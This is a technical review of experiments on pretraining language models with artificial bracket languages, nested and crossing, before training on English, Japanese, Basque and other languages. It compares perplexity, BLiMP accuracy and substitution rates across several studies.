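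Wen and colleagues trained two-layer transformers with one head to predict a closing bracket from everything before it. The strings had fewer than 28 symbols, two bracket types and at most four brackets open at once. Every network was at least 97% accurate. Most of their attention patterns did not look like a stack, and the patterns varied with the random starting weights. On one test string, the average difference between two networks' patterns was 2.20 with position encodings, compared with 2.85 between random patterns. Networks restricted to equal attention weights were more than 99% accurate.

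Attention can also match a language's structure when the network's rule fails on longer strings. In one of Wang and Steinert-Threlkeld's transformers for repeated words, the highest attention weight fell on the matching letter in the other half 93.4% of the time at the training lengths, which suggests a mechanism for comparing the halves. However, transformers trained on this language dropped to chance when the word was one letter longer than in training.

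The balance condition was a better guide to how networks behaved on long strings than their attention patterns were. When Wen and colleagues tested networks on strings of 400 to 500 symbols, those that violated the condition more tended to be less accurate. Violations too small to matter over 28 symbols can add up over 500. Wen and colleagues then added a training penalty that applied whenever extra matched pairs at the start of a string changed the network's output. The violations shrank, and accuracy on long strings improved.

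Some networks compute an explicit structure for each string, which can be compared with the true bracket pairs. Arps, Sajjad and Kallmeyer (2025), in *Understanding Syntactic Generalization in Structure-inducing Language Models*, trained three such designs on nested strings of up to 96 tokens, at most seven levels deep. At the training lengths, all three almost always gave a correct string a higher probability than a version with swapped or mismatched brackets. With 64 bracket types, UDGN linked between 72% and 84% of tokens to the right partner, depending on the run. StructFormer linked 7.6%, although its accuracy on the probability test was just as close to perfect at those lengths.

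Arps and colleagues found that the designs performed differently on strings of up to 192 tokens from a variant in which some brackets have no fixed type, much as "fish" can be singular or plural. GPST, which builds a tree as it generates the string, did best, and its performance dropped least when the altered brackets were far apart. UDGN beat an ordinary transformer by 8.8 percentage points on strings with swapped brackets, while StructFormer was only slightly better than the transformer.

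*Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers* (2026) reports causal evidence of stacks inside transformers for one-type brackets and for crossing brackets with two to eight types. For these languages, a stack doesn't need to hold more information than a counter. If every item on a stack is the same, only its height matters. Suzgun and colleagues define a counter as exactly this kind of stack. Two-type nesting is the simplest bracket language in which the order of the items also matters.

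## Does practice on crossing brackets help a model learn human language more than practice on nested ones?

The evidence is mixed. In 2023 Papadimitriou and Jurafsky found that practice on crossing brackets prepared a transformer better than practice on nested ones for English, Japanese and Basque. Earlier experiments found either a tie or an advantage for nesting, and a later comparison in six languages on balance favoured nesting. The studies also differ in how they write the brackets, how much of the network they retrain and how often they repeat the practice, and each choice can affect which kind of practice helps more.

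### The transfer method and the first result

In a transfer experiment, a network trains first on brackets and then on human text, and its perplexity on new text shows how well the brackets prepared it. Between the two stages, experimenters usually replace the network's embeddings, because the old ones represent brackets rather than words. The other weights carry over, so the network mostly transfers a way of relating tokens to each other.

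Papadimitriou and Jurafsky introduced a strict version of this method in 2020. They trained LSTMs with three layers on one corpus each, then froze every weight except the embeddings and trained those on Spanish. The network could learn which Spanish words resemble each other, but it had to combine them in the way it had learned from the first corpus. They repeated every experiment with five random seeds, which set the starting weights and other chance elements of training. The average perplexities on Spanish were:

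| first corpus | perplexity on Spanish |
|---|---|
| random tokens, all equally common | 513.66 |
| random tokens, as common as Spanish words | 493.15 |
| piano music | 256.15 |
| nested pairs | 170.98 |
| crossing pairs | 170.30 |
| Java code | 139.11 |
| Japanese | 108.48 |
| English | 85.30 |
| Spanish | 52.33 |

Both bracket corpora were far better than random tokens with the same frequencies, and neither was better than the other. The gap of 0.68 between them was smaller than the standard deviation across seeds (1.02 for nested pairs and 1.48 for crossing ones). Papadimitriou and Jurafsky concluded that LSTMs gain from learning to link pairs of tokens, even when the pairs don't nest.

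The two corpora had different dependency distances, but both used the same number for an opening bracket and its closing bracket, which is unusual. A nested string might read 5 84 84 5, for example. A network can do fairly well on such strings by learning that recent tokens tend to come back, which is also true of words in ordinary text. It could learn this from either corpus, which could have hidden a difference between their effects.

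### Separate tokens for opening and closing

Ri and Tsuruoka (2022), in *Pretraining with Artificial Language*, objected that the linked words in a sentence are usually different words, like "I" and "am". They built a nested and a crossing corpus in which both ends of a pair were the same token, and another two in which the ends were different tokens. They then trained LSTMs and transformers of equal size, with 6.9 million weights, on 12.8 million artificial sentences as long as those in English Wikipedia. As in 2020, they froze the network and trained only new word embeddings, this time on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text. They ran the practice three times for each corpus and the English training three times after each practice run. The table gives the mean perplexity and standard deviation of the resulting nine models:

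| network | ends of a pair | nested | crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | same token | 203.8 ± 7.7 | 232.9 ± 30.0 |
| LSTM | different tokens | 175.7 ± 4.3 | 187.2 ± 10.7 |
| transformer | same token | 212.4 ± 8.8 | 191.9 ± 11.8 |
| transformer | different tokens | 160.6 ± 1.6 | 175.7 ± 4.3 |

When the opening and closing brackets in a pair were the same token, nesting did better in the LSTM and crossing did better in the transformer, and Ri and Tsuruoka drew no conclusion. When they were different tokens, perplexity fell in all four comparisons and nesting did better in both networks. Ri and Tsuruoka concluded that nesting is useful and that the earlier tie came from how the 2020 corpora wrote their pairs.

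They did not match dependency distances between the nested and crossing data. Their crossing generator puts the tokens of a sentence in random order, ensuring only that each opening token precedes its partner. In a sentence of 20 tokens, this makes 10% of partners neighbours. Their nested generator opens a new pair with probability 0.4, which makes about 64% of partners neighbours at the same length. Nesting could therefore have helped by training the network to look at nearby words.

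A further experiment fits that explanation. Ri and Tsuruoka trained small transformers to fill in hidden tokens in the same corpora, then tested how well they could support a parser, a program that finds the grammatical links in English sentences. Nested practice again helped more than crossing practice. They also trained simple classifiers to recover neighbouring tokens from the network's output at a given position. These recovered tokens up to two positions away more accurately after nested practice, and Ri and Tsuruoka suggest that this may be why it helped the parser. A corpus in which most partners are neighbours could have that effect whether or not its links cross. In the next-token experiments, though, higher classifier accuracy did not correspond to better transfer among the bracket corpora.

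### Longer links can reverse the ranking

Chiang and Lee (2021), in *On the Transferability of Pre-trained Language Models*, varied the distance directly. They trained transformers to fill in hidden tokens in crossing corpora with different maximum distances, and in one nested corpus. The ends of each pair were the same token. They then trained all the weights further on six tests of English comprehension from a collection called GLUE. Models without any practice averaged 61.6 points on these tests, and the gains over that score were:

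| practice corpus | average gain, six tests | gain on sentence similarity | average gain, other five |
|---|---|---|---|
| crossing, distance up to 2 | 7.2 | 19.9 | 4.6 |
| crossing, distance up to 4 | 10.7 | 49.4 | 3.0 |
| crossing, distance up to 6 | 13.5 | 55.3 | 5.2 |
| crossing, distance up to 128 | 14.5 | 58.5 | 5.7 |
| nested | 12.0 | 43.4 | 5.8 |

Practice on crossing brackets did worse than practice on nested ones when the maximum distance between paired brackets in the crossing data was short, and better when it was long. An experimenter could therefore get either ranking by choosing that distance. Most of the variation comes from one test, in which the model rates how similar two sentences are in meaning. On the other five tests, nested practice and crossing practice with the longest maximum distance gave almost the same average gain.

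Chiang and Lee concluded that hierarchical structure may matter little for transfer and that longer dependencies help. Ri and Tsuruoka's results could mean that shorter ones help. Chiang and Lee retrained the whole network for comprehension tests, while Ri and Tsuruoka froze it and measured perplexity. Both studies have the same problem, because comparing nested with crossing brackets is not very informative if the distances between paired brackets also differ.

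### The distance-matched experiment of 2023

Papadimitriou and Jurafsky dealt with this problem in 2023 by giving the crossing corpus the same distances between paired brackets as the nested one. They also used separate opening and closing tokens and replaced the LSTM with GPT-2-small, a transformer with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. Every network started from random weights and trained on one artificial corpus of 1 billion tokens. Training took 5,000 steps of 512 strings, each 512 tokens long, so each network went through its corpus about 1.3 times.

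The network needed 50,257 embeddings for human text but had only 500 from practice. Papadimitriou and Jurafsky filled the new table by sampling the old embeddings at random, so each bracket's embedding became the starting point for about 100 new tokens. They chose this method because earlier work had found that it transferred much better than fresh random embeddings. They then fine-tuned each network on Wikipedia text, with two passes through 103 million tokens of English, two through 129 million tokens of Japanese, and four through 63 million tokens of Basque.

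Two control corpora had the same vocabulary and token frequencies as the two bracket corpora. One was a stream of random tokens. The other repeated every block of ten random tokens once, which created very simple links between tokens. The frequencies had to match because Papadimitriou and Jurafsky found in a separate experiment that random tokens were better practice when a few of them were very common, as in human vocabularies, than when all were equally common.

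In all three languages, perplexity was lowest after practice on crossing brackets, higher after nested brackets, higher still after repeated blocks, and highest after random tokens. Each result is an average over five fine-tuning runs with different seeds.

In the second experiment's corpora, each opening bracket had a 1% or 10% chance of following the crossing rule and otherwise followed the nested rule. For each crossing bracket, the program drew a distance and put the closing bracket that far away, even if that broke up a nested pair. Compared with pure nesting, the 1% mixture lowered perplexity by an average of 5 points and the 10% mixture by 9. Torstensson and Holmström note that fully crossing brackets were only slightly better than the 10% mixture.

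The gain from the 1% mixture is surprisingly large for such a small change. A string of 512 tokens has roughly 256 opening brackets, so only two or three follow the crossing rule. If their distances come from the nested distribution, about half close at the next position, where they cannot cross anything. That leaves, on average, little more than one pair per string that could cross another.

### Does context-sensitivity explain the ranking?

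Papadimitriou and Jurafsky conclude that context-sensitivity is a better inductive bias than recursion, by which they mean the nesting of structures inside others of the same kind. Matching the distances supports part of this conclusion, because it makes it unlikely that crossing practice helped more only because its links were longer or shorter overall, the most tempting explanation given the GLUE results.

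But the closing bracket was also less predictable in the crossing corpus. Practice tracking many open brackets could help with text, where a sentence may refer back to any of several people or things mentioned earlier.

The repeated-block corpus tests whether crossing links are enough to make a corpus better practice than a nested one. When a block of ten tokens repeats, each token links to its copy ten positions later, and all ten links cross one another. Nested strings have no crossings, yet they were better practice than repeated blocks in all three languages, so crossing links alone are not enough. However, a network can predict each copied token by looking back a fixed ten positions, and crossing may still help when a token's partner is harder to find.

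The order of the three structured corpora also follows the Chomsky hierarchy, from regular to context-free to beyond context-free. A corpus might give a better start because it comes from a higher class or because its partners are harder to predict. These three corpora cannot separate the two explanations, because partners become harder to predict in the same order: the partner is always in the same place in repeated blocks, always on top of the stack in nested strings, and uncertain in crossing ones.

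Papadimitriou and Jurafsky relate the mixtures to the view that human language is mildly context-sensitive. For linguists, "mildly" means a limit on which patterns a grammar can produce, whereas the mixtures only make crossing rare. Every opening bracket in a string from the 1% mixture could happen to follow the crossing rule, so the mixture can produce the same patterns as the fully crossing generator, only much less often. Its success is evidence that rare crossings may help, but it doesn't show whether limiting the possible crossing patterns would help.

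### What seeds over fine-tuning leave out

The 2023 experiment used five seeds only for the fine-tuning on human text. Its results therefore show how much perplexity varies when the same practised network is fine-tuned repeatedly on the same language, but not how much it would vary if the practice started from different random weights or used a newly generated corpus.

The claim is about the corpora, but each corpus had only one practice run. If practice runs on the same corpus differed by a standard deviation of 5 perplexity points, the difference between two corpora would have a standard deviation of about 7 points by chance alone, because the variances of the two runs add. A gain of 5 points for the 1% mixture could then easily arise by chance. More fine-tuning runs would narrow the error bars without reducing this variation.

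The ranking is the same in English, Japanese and Basque, which makes it less likely to depend on something peculiar to English. But Papadimitriou and Jurafsky fine-tuned each practised network on all three languages, so one lucky practice run on crossing brackets could have lowered the perplexity in all of them.

The 2023 results don't show how much the practice runs varied. In the 2020 LSTM experiments, the standard deviations for bracket corpora were below 1.5 points, and with variation that small, a difference of 5 or 9 points would be convincing. In Ri and Tsuruoka's experiments, which repeated the practice three times, the standard deviations ranged from 1.6 to 30.

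### Crossing practice against no practice

The 2023 experiment also had no baseline trained on human text from random weights, without prior practice. Its control was a GPT-2 that had already learned English, with its embeddings shuffled, which Papadimitriou and Jurafsky included to show the effect of relearning a vocabulary. The ranking therefore shows which corpus was the best practice, but not whether any of them was better than none. A corpus could beat random tokens and still be no better than no practice, because practice on random tokens can do harm. Ri and Tsuruoka found that it often left a network worse than one with untrained, frozen weights, especially in LSTMs. They suggest that the network learns to ignore its input, since earlier tokens never help it predict the next one.

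Torstensson and Holmström supplied the missing baseline in 2025, in a paper for a workshop on grammar-based language processing. They wanted to improve English models, and they hoped that brackets with more realistic links would give better practice. They used the same size of GPT-2, the same number of practice steps, the same English corpus and the same way of filling the embedding table. These are their perplexities, averaged over five seeds:

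| practice | perplexity on English |
|---|---|
| none | 36.04 ± 0.07 |
| mixture with 10% crossing brackets | 69.66 ± 6.44 |
| links placed as in English sentences | 261.60 ± 69.29 |

Compared with no practice, practice on the mixture nearly doubled perplexity, and practice on the researchers' own corpus raised it much more. The researchers also failed to reproduce the perplexity reported for the mixture in 2023, as theirs was well above it. They think the most likely reason is a difference in training settings that the 2023 paper does not give. They suggest that no practice did best because the practiced networks drew their embeddings from the old table, which may set a network back so far that 103 million tokens of English are too few for it to recover.

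Torstensson and Holmström's corpus differed from the mixture in several ways at once. It contained only distances found in the English data, and its strings varied in length. They add that grammatical links may be less useful practice than links of meaning, especially over long distances, and that this corpus was harder for their networks to learn. The notation may have added to the difficulty, because nothing marked which tokens had partners. Both ends of a pair were the same number, and the generator put a random number in any position left without a partner. The study does not compare nesting with crossing, and its failure is weak evidence about whether realistic distances help.

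With practice on the mixture, the standard deviation across seeds was 6.44, about 90 times the baseline's and similar in size to the gains of 5 and 9 points in the 2023 mixtures. If results in the original experiment varied as much, five runs per corpus would give only a rough estimate of gains of that size.

In other set-ups, practice on brackets does help compared with no practice. Hu and colleagues report a loss on English web text of 3.741 after crossing practice and 3.780 without it, or about 4% lower perplexity. The set-ups differ in their proportion of brackets to text, which could matter. The networks of 2023 and those of Torstensson and Holmström were trained on 1.3 billion tokens of brackets before about 200 million tokens of English, counting both passes. Riazhskykh and colleagues, who often found gains for English, used 33 million tokens of brackets and 655 million of text.

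The measured gain from practice also depends on the starting weights of the network trained without it. In *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) reproduced a published gain from practice on different artificial data, patterns that spread over a grid. Practice lowered perplexity by 5.4% with the original starting weights. When they drew the first word embeddings from a much narrower range, both networks improved, but the one without practice improved more and caught up. For crossing brackets, they tried several kinds of starting weights for each method and kept the best. Practice still helped when 50 or 100 million tokens of text followed, but the advantage was gone by 1 billion.

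The ranking of practice corpora can depend on how much text the model trains on afterward. *What Survives the Reset* (Fittschen, Messner and colleagues, 2026) compared practice on crossing brackets with practice on human language. Each network was given fresh embeddings before it went on to English. After 10 million words of English, the best English practice had lowered perplexity by 45% and the best crossing practice by 11%. By 300 million words, crossing practice was ahead. The study did not test nested brackets, but the ranking of nested and crossing practice might reverse in a similar way. The 2023 experiment would not have shown such a reversal, because it used only one amount of text for each language.

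### Later comparisons of nesting and crossing

Budnikov and Yamshchikov compared the two corpora in 2025 with a transformer of 8 million weights. After the practice they trained it on simple English stories in three stages. They first adjusted only the embeddings, then also the scaling factors in layer normalisation, and finally the whole last layer as well. This shows how much of the practised network has to change before it can handle English. The last column is for their additional corpus of crossing brackets in shuffled runs of 16 tokens. The values are losses on English, in nats per token:

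| weights adjusted for English | nested | crossing | crossing, with shuffled runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| embeddings | 2.8 | 2.7 | 2.4 |
| also layer normalisation | 2.7 | 2.6 | 2.3 |
| also the last layer | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.0 |

Crossing practice led to a loss 0.1 lower than nested practice at the first two stages and the same loss at the third. Budnikov and Yamshchikov treat losses within 0.2 of each other as close, so by their standard this is a tie. Practice on the shuffled corpus gave clearly better results than either. That corpus has the same closing rule as the plain crossing corpus, so the rule cannot be the reason. A network of the same size trained entirely on English reached a loss of 1.2, but all of its weights were trained on English, so it is a poor baseline for judging whether the brackets helped.

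They also tested the models on 120 short sentences, each with a gap and two possible words to fill it. The score is the log-probability of the right word minus that of the wrong one. With only the embeddings adjusted, the average was 0.15 after nested practice and 0.16 after crossing practice. With all three stages, the averages were 0.16 and 0.22, compared with 0.44 for the model trained only on English. About half of the gap between 0.16 and 0.22 comes from the ten questions on singular and plural. Nested practice scored higher, 0.45 to 0.36, on the ten questions about subject-verb agreement, where one might expect hierarchical practice to help. These differences are weak evidence for either corpus, because each topic has only ten questions and there is no measure of variation between training runs.

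Kumar, Lango and Dušek (2025), in *Pretraining Language Models with LoRA and Artificial Languages*, found a clearer advantage for crossing brackets on a test of grammar. They trained BERT, a transformer that fills in hidden words, on bracket corpora that followed the 2023 rules, with distances matched. They then froze its weights and trained a small set of added ones on 10 million words of English. The test, BLiMP, uses pairs of nearly identical sentences. A model is correct when it gives the grammatical one the higher probability, so guessing yields about 50%. Models scored 58.18% after practice on crossing brackets and 55.99% after practice on nested ones, compared with 56.26% for a model trained in the ordinary way on the same English text, with no bracket practice.

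However, both practised models also started with word embeddings that a simpler program had learned from the English text. With random embeddings instead, the model that practised on crossing brackets scored 52.66%, slightly below the 53.09% of a model with the same added weights and no practice. With the learned embeddings, the crossing model scored 57.51% before it trained on any English sentences, compared with 52.25% for the nested one. Most of the crossing model's final score was therefore in place before the English training, and it is hard to say what the brackets contributed to learning from text. Kumar and colleagues do not report how much any of these scores varied between random seeds.

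Riazhskykh and colleagues repeated the whole procedure, practice included, with three seeds for every setting. They trained three sizes of transformer on Albanian, Czech, Danish, Dutch, English and Finnish. They measured how much less training a practised model needed to reach the final loss of an unpractised one, counting the brackets as part of its training. The table gives this saving for English, in per cent, for their smallest model with the tokenizer of the Llama models (a tokenizer is the program that splits text into tokens):

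| run | nested, 64 types | crossing, 64 types | nested, 128 types | crossing, 128 types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.9 | 19.9 | 19.9 | 15.9 |
| 2 | 14.9 | 13.9 | 17.9 | 9.9 |
| 3 | 19.9 | 21.9 | 23.9 | 19.9 |

Nested practice saved more than crossing practice in every run with 128 bracket types, but crossing practice was slightly ahead in two of the three runs with 64 types. A study with only one seed and one vocabulary size could therefore have ranked either kind of practice first.

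Of the six languages, English varied least between runs, and the smallest models varied less than the larger ones. In the largest model with Google's Gemma tokenizer, nested practice with 64 types saved 16% of English training in one run but added 17% and 22% in the other two. The measure probably contributes to these swings, because loss falls very slowly near the end of training, so a tiny difference in loss can correspond to a large share of the training steps.

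Among the smallest models, nested practice helped consistently in more settings than crossing practice did. Each closing rule has 24 settings, which combine six languages, two tokenizers and two numbers of bracket types. Nested practice helped in all three runs in 14 settings, and crossing practice in 6. With the Llama tokenizer alone, the counts were 10 of 12 for nesting and 5 of 12 for crossing. The Gemma tokenizer makes the practice a different task, because it splits the number that stands for a bracket into digits and so turns one bracket into several tokens.

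This is the broadest direct comparison, and it favours nesting. It does not contradict the 2023 result outright, because Riazhskykh and colleagues do not report matching the distances between paired brackets. They refer to the implementation of Hu and colleagues, in which paired brackets are adjacent far more often when nested than when crossing. The nested advantage could come from those shorter distances, as it could in Ri and Tsuruoka's experiments.

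If practice on crossing brackets teaches a network to handle crossing dependencies, it should help more with languages that have more of them. Riazhskykh and colleagues also tested this prediction by comparing the share of crossing dependencies in their texts in each language with the gains of the smallest models. They found no positive relationship that held across runs or in the averages. They could have missed a weak one, because the gains were noisy and the sample was only six European languages.

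## Does the benefit depend on what transformers can compute?

Crossing links in a human language don't seem to predict how much bracket practice helps, so the benefit may depend on the network instead. Hu and colleagues proposed that a useful practice language has hierarchical dependencies and can be defined by a C-RASP program. They take the second property as a sign that transformers will generalise to longer strings. Crossing brackets have both properties, but nested brackets of several types have only the first, so they should be worse practice.

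The experiments support the part of the hypothesis about hierarchy much better than the part about C-RASP. The first version of the paper said the results supported the whole hypothesis, but the published version claims only "modest" support for the C-RASP part.

### Four languages and four controls

| practice language | example | hierarchical, according to Hu and colleagues | has a C-RASP program |
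|---|---|---|---|
| one-type nesting | `( ( ( ) ) )` | yes | yes |
| many-type nesting | `( [ { } ] )` | yes | no |
| crossing | `( [ { ] ) }` | yes | yes |
| copy language | 1 2 3 1 2 3 | no | no |

It is debatable whether crossing brackets are hierarchical, because a string with overlapping pairs need not form a tree.

Every language in the table that has a C-RASP program is also hierarchical. Random strings come closest to an exception, since a program that accepts everything defines the set of all strings. Hu and colleagues used two kinds of random string as controls, one with two symbols and one with many integers. Their other controls were practice on English web text that the network did not see again, and no practice.

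They used Pythia, an openly available family of transformers, in a version with 160 million weights. After practice, each network trained for 10,000 steps on English web text, or about 655 million tokens. They tried four lengths of practice for each formal language, from 500 to 4,000 steps, and reported the best. The controls practised for 500 steps only, which gives the formal languages a small advantage. The results, with the spread that they report, were:

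| practice | loss on English | BLiMP accuracy | retrieval loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 3.780 ± 0.018 | 0.710 ± 0.011 | 3.393 ± 0.003 |
| one-type nesting | 3.760 ± 0.016 | 0.717 ± 0.004 | 3.373 ± 0.014 |
| many-type nesting | 3.743 ± 0.016 | 0.719 ± 0.003 | 3.338 ± 0.019 |
| crossing | 3.741 ± 0.014 | 0.718 ± 0.007 | 3.297 ± 0.012 |
| copy language | 3.792 ± 0.018 | 0.714 ± 0.003 | 3.341 ± 0.021 |
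| English text | 3.754 ± 0.017 | 0.710 ± 0.003 | 3.354 ± 0.005 |
| random, two symbols | 3.810 ± 0.015 | 0.712 ± 0.004 | 3.416 ± 0.016 |
| random integers | 3.798 ± 0.015 | 0.712 ± 0.006 | 3.409 ± 0.006 |

Compared with no practice, practice on many-type nesting brackets lowered perplexity on English by 3.6%, and practice on crossing brackets lowered it by 3.8%. The difference between the two is far smaller than the reported spread. Both gains are small, but after either kind of practice, the network had a lower loss on 99.8% of the test documents than it did without practice.

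Practice on random strings did harm, so not all practice data helps. The effect of the copy language is unclear, although Hu and colleagues call it harmful too. The loss rose by 0.012, less than the spread, and the network still did better than the one without practice on 56% of documents.

### Grammar and repeated lists

BLiMP includes pairs such as "Only Bill would ever complain" and "Even Bill would ever complain", where only the first is grammatical. The gain of almost one percentage point after training on nested or crossing brackets is smaller than the spread for the network without that training, so it is weak evidence of better grammar overall.

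The biggest change was in sentences where a word such as "ever" needs another word, such as "only", to permit it. Accuracy rose from 51.7% without practice to 58.6% after nested practice and 58.3% after crossing practice. It also reached 56.8% after practice on the copy language, so most of this gain does not require hierarchical practice. On subject-verb agreement, the link that nested brackets are supposed to model, accuracy rose from 74.5% to 75.8% after either nested or crossing practice.

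Crossing practice had a clear lead only on verbatim retrieval. In this test, a short story mentions a list of words, such as "window, door, roof", and repeats it a few sentences later. The network should give the repeated words a high probability. Crossing practice lowered the loss by 0.096 and nested practice by 0.055. Practice on the copy language, which resembles the test most closely, did no better than nested practice.

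Crossing practice probably helps with repeated lists without building induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever followed it. Fittschen and colleagues looked for these heads in a similar transformer and found none after crossing practice. When the network was then trained on English, it formed them no earlier than an unpractised network did.

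### How much text does the practice replace?

Hu and colleagues also express the benefit as a substitution rate, the number of text steps saved per step of practice. In their example, a network without practice needs 10,000 steps of text to reach a certain loss, while a network with 500 steps of practice needs only 6,000. The rate is

(10,000 − 6,000) / 500 = 8

The practised network took 6,500 steps in total, so it reached the same loss with 35% less training.

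The measured rates were 3.57 for many-type nesting and 7.15 for crossing, which makes crossing look twice as good. But the best practice length was 1,000 steps for nesting and 500 for crossing. Multiplying each rate by its practice length gives the number of text steps saved:

| practice | practice steps | rate | text steps saved | total training saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| many-type nesting | 1,000 | 3.57 | 3,570 | 26% |
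| crossing | 500 | 7.15 | 3,575 | 31% |
| English text | 500 | 6.65 | 3,325 | 28% |

Practice on nested and crossing brackets reduced the text needed for training by almost exactly the same amount. Crossing practice took 500 steps rather than 1,000, which accounts for nearly all of the difference in total training saved.

The rate also depends on how long the experimenters made the practice phase, because it is an average over the whole phase. If the early steps bring most of the benefit, a shorter phase would have a higher rate. For example, if 500 steps of nested practice saved more than 1,785 steps of text, the nested rate at that length would be higher than 3.57. At the best length, one more step of practice brings almost no benefit, so the marginal rate would be close to zero for both languages.

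Crossing practice may not need exactly half as many steps as nested practice. Its best length, 500 steps, was the shortest tested, so an even shorter phase might have worked better. The learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights, was also set to rise over the first 1,000 steps of every phase, so the 500-step crossing phase ended partway through the rise. If the rise was linear, as is usual, the crossing network stopped practising at half the maximum learning rate, while the nested network reached the maximum. The sum of the learning rates over all steps would then be four times as large for nested practice as for crossing practice. A different schedule could therefore change which practice lengths work best.

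The most surprising rate is for English text, where 500 steps replaced 3,325 later steps of the same kind of text by this measure. The extra text can hardly be worth more than six times its own length, so part of the benefit probably comes from training in two phases. Hu and colleagues point out that this control differs from training for longer because the learning rate warms up twice.

A substitution rate above 1 therefore does not show that a network learns more from brackets than from text. The fairer comparison is between training on crossing brackets and the text control. Training on crossing brackets saved only 250 more steps of text than the control did, and its final loss was 0.013 lower, which is about the size of the spread.

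The rate can also exaggerate or understate differences in loss. Practice on English text reduced loss only two thirds as much as practice on crossing brackets, but saved 93% as many text steps.

Even the comparison of losses may be unfair to English text. Stern and colleagues found that resetting the optimiser between the two phases worsened the final loss of their text control. The optimiser, which updates the weights, keeps running averages of earlier updates, and a reset erases them. They recommend training the text control without interruption. In their experiments with equal computation, bracket practice never beat ordinary text.

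### Too much practice does harm

For all three bracket languages, English loss fell with more practice up to a point, then rose. Practice on the copy language did not help at any length. Riazhskykh and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they tried 500, 1,000 and 2,000 steps of nested practice before training on Czech. The average saving over three runs was largest at 1,000 steps, which was also the best length for nesting in English.

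A likely reason is that practice teaches the network some habits that help with text and others that help only with brackets. Once it has learned the useful ones, further practice mostly adds habits it must later unlearn. This would also explain why a language can be good practice even if the network never masters it. Neither experiment tests this explanation directly.

### Corpora that imitate crossing brackets

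Perhaps crossing practice helps because of simple patterns among neighbouring tokens, and the long links between brackets don't matter. Hu and colleagues tested this with three imitation corpora, each as large as the original crossing corpus. They made them with simple models that had counted how often tokens occurred, alone or in short sequences, in that corpus:

- The one-token model draws each token according to its overall frequency.
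- The two-token model also takes the previous token into account.
- The three-token model takes the previous two tokens into account.

The bracket types are about equally common in the original, so the one-token corpus is close to a string of random integers. In the original, an opening bracket is immediately followed by its matching closing bracket about 11% of the time, more than ten times as often as by any other particular closing bracket. The two-token model reproduces that preference. None of the three models can ensure that a bracket closes if it does not close almost immediately.

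Training on any of the three imitations helped less than training on real crossing brackets. Of the three, the one-token corpus helped least and the three-token corpus helped most, so short patterns may account for part of the benefit. The rest must come from something that spans more than three tokens.

The imitation corpora remove all the reliable long links, so this result does not show that the network needs hierarchy or a rule that C-RASP can define. A corpus with long links of some other kind might have worked as well as the original.

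Hu and colleagues did not make imitations of nested brackets, which would have been a useful comparison. More than half of the nested brackets in their set-up are next to their partners, so a two-token model would capture much more of the nested corpus than of the crossing one. If practice on the nested imitation helped almost as much as practice on real nesting, that would suggest that nesting and crossing help for different reasons.

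They also tried 32, 64, 128 and 256 bracket types in the crossing corpus. Practice worked best with 128 types on all three tests, but the main comparison used 64. They did not vary the number for nesting, so the near-tie between nesting and crossing might not hold with a different number of types.

### Do the bracket heads stay in use?

If practice on brackets gives the network a mechanism that it later uses for English, removing that mechanism should make the network worse at English. Hu and colleagues trained a network on crossing brackets, then used a pruning procedure to find the half of its attention heads that mattered most for predicting brackets. They then trained the whole network on English, switched off half the heads by replacing each one's output with its average, and tested the network on English again.

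| attention heads left on | loss on English | BLiMP accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| all | 3.741 | 0.718 |
| the half chosen for brackets | 4.23 | 0.691 |
| a random half | 4.76 | 0.652 |
| the half not chosen for brackets | 5.90 | 0.583 |

The heads that mattered for brackets also mattered for English. With only those heads, perplexity was about 69, compared with 117 for a random half of the heads and 365 for the half without the bracket heads.

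It is less clear that the heads did the same job for brackets and for text. Stern and colleagues kept testing their networks on crossing brackets during the later training on text, and performance began to fall as soon as that training started. The heads could have stayed important while their function changed.

The pruning test also lacks a comparison with other kinds of practice. Heads that change a lot during the first phase might remain important afterwards whatever the practice data. Repeating the test after practice on English text or random strings would show whether the effect is specific to brackets. Repeating it after practice on nested brackets would show whether different heads remain important for the two bracket languages.

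In *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025), Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues raise the simpler possibility that practice might help just by changing the overall size of the weights. Practice on random strings does harm, which suggests that not every change of size helps. But practice on brackets may change the weights by a different amount, so the explanation could still be right.

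With only the attention heads left from training on brackets switched on, accuracy on subject-verb agreement fell by 12.1 percentage points, the largest drop on any part of BLiMP. This counts somewhat against the view that these heads represent hierarchy, because agreement across an embedded clause is the usual example of a nested dependency in English.

Hu and colleagues answer that the agreement sentences in BLiMP are short and simple and mostly require knowing the forms of words. This is plausible because a sentence of about four words has little room for embedding. But agreement between a determiner and a noun, as in "this book" and "these books", also depends on word forms, and accuracy on it fell by only 0.2 points, so a simple division between structure and word forms does not explain both results.

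### The run with a billion weights

Hu and colleagues repeated the crossing experiment with a Pythia model of 1 billion weights. The unpractised model trained on 1.63 billion tokens of English. The practised model reached the same loss after 1.10 billion tokens in total, so the saving was

1 − 1.10 / 1.63 ≈ 33%

and the substitution rate was about 17. Crossing practice also beat practice on English text on all three tests.

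Stern and colleagues put the difference in final loss at only about 0.6%, or 2% in perplexity, despite the one-third saving in training. The smaller model's perplexity had improved by almost twice as much, although its saving in training was slightly lower. The saving is again large because loss falls so slowly near the end of training.

The larger model was also trained on little text for its size, at 1.6 tokens per weight. Riazhskykh and colleagues give 20 to 25 as a usual target for efficient training. They also note that the 33% figure comes from a single run. That run shows that practice on crossing brackets can help a model of this size early in training. The larger experiment did not include nested brackets or the copy language, so it provides no evidence about C-RASP.

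### Does C-RASP explain the ranking?

The hypothesis predicts that one-type nesting will be at least as good as many-type nesting, because both are hierarchical and only one-type nesting has a C-RASP program. But one-type nesting had a higher loss, 3.760 compared with 3.743, and also did worse on retrieval.

The number of tokens offers a way out for the hypothesis. One-type nesting has two tokens and many-type nesting has 128, so a network that practises on one type never has to remember which kind of bracket it opened. The random strings give a rough idea of how much vocabulary matters. Practice on two random symbols led to a loss 0.012 higher than practice on random integers. Measured against the random control with the more similar vocabulary, the bracket languages look almost equal:

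| practice | loss | loss after random practice | improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| one-type nesting | 3.760 | 3.810 | 0.050 |
| many-type nesting | 3.743 | 3.798 | 0.055 |
| crossing | 3.741 | 3.798 | 0.057 |
| copy language | 3.792 | 3.798 | 0.006 |

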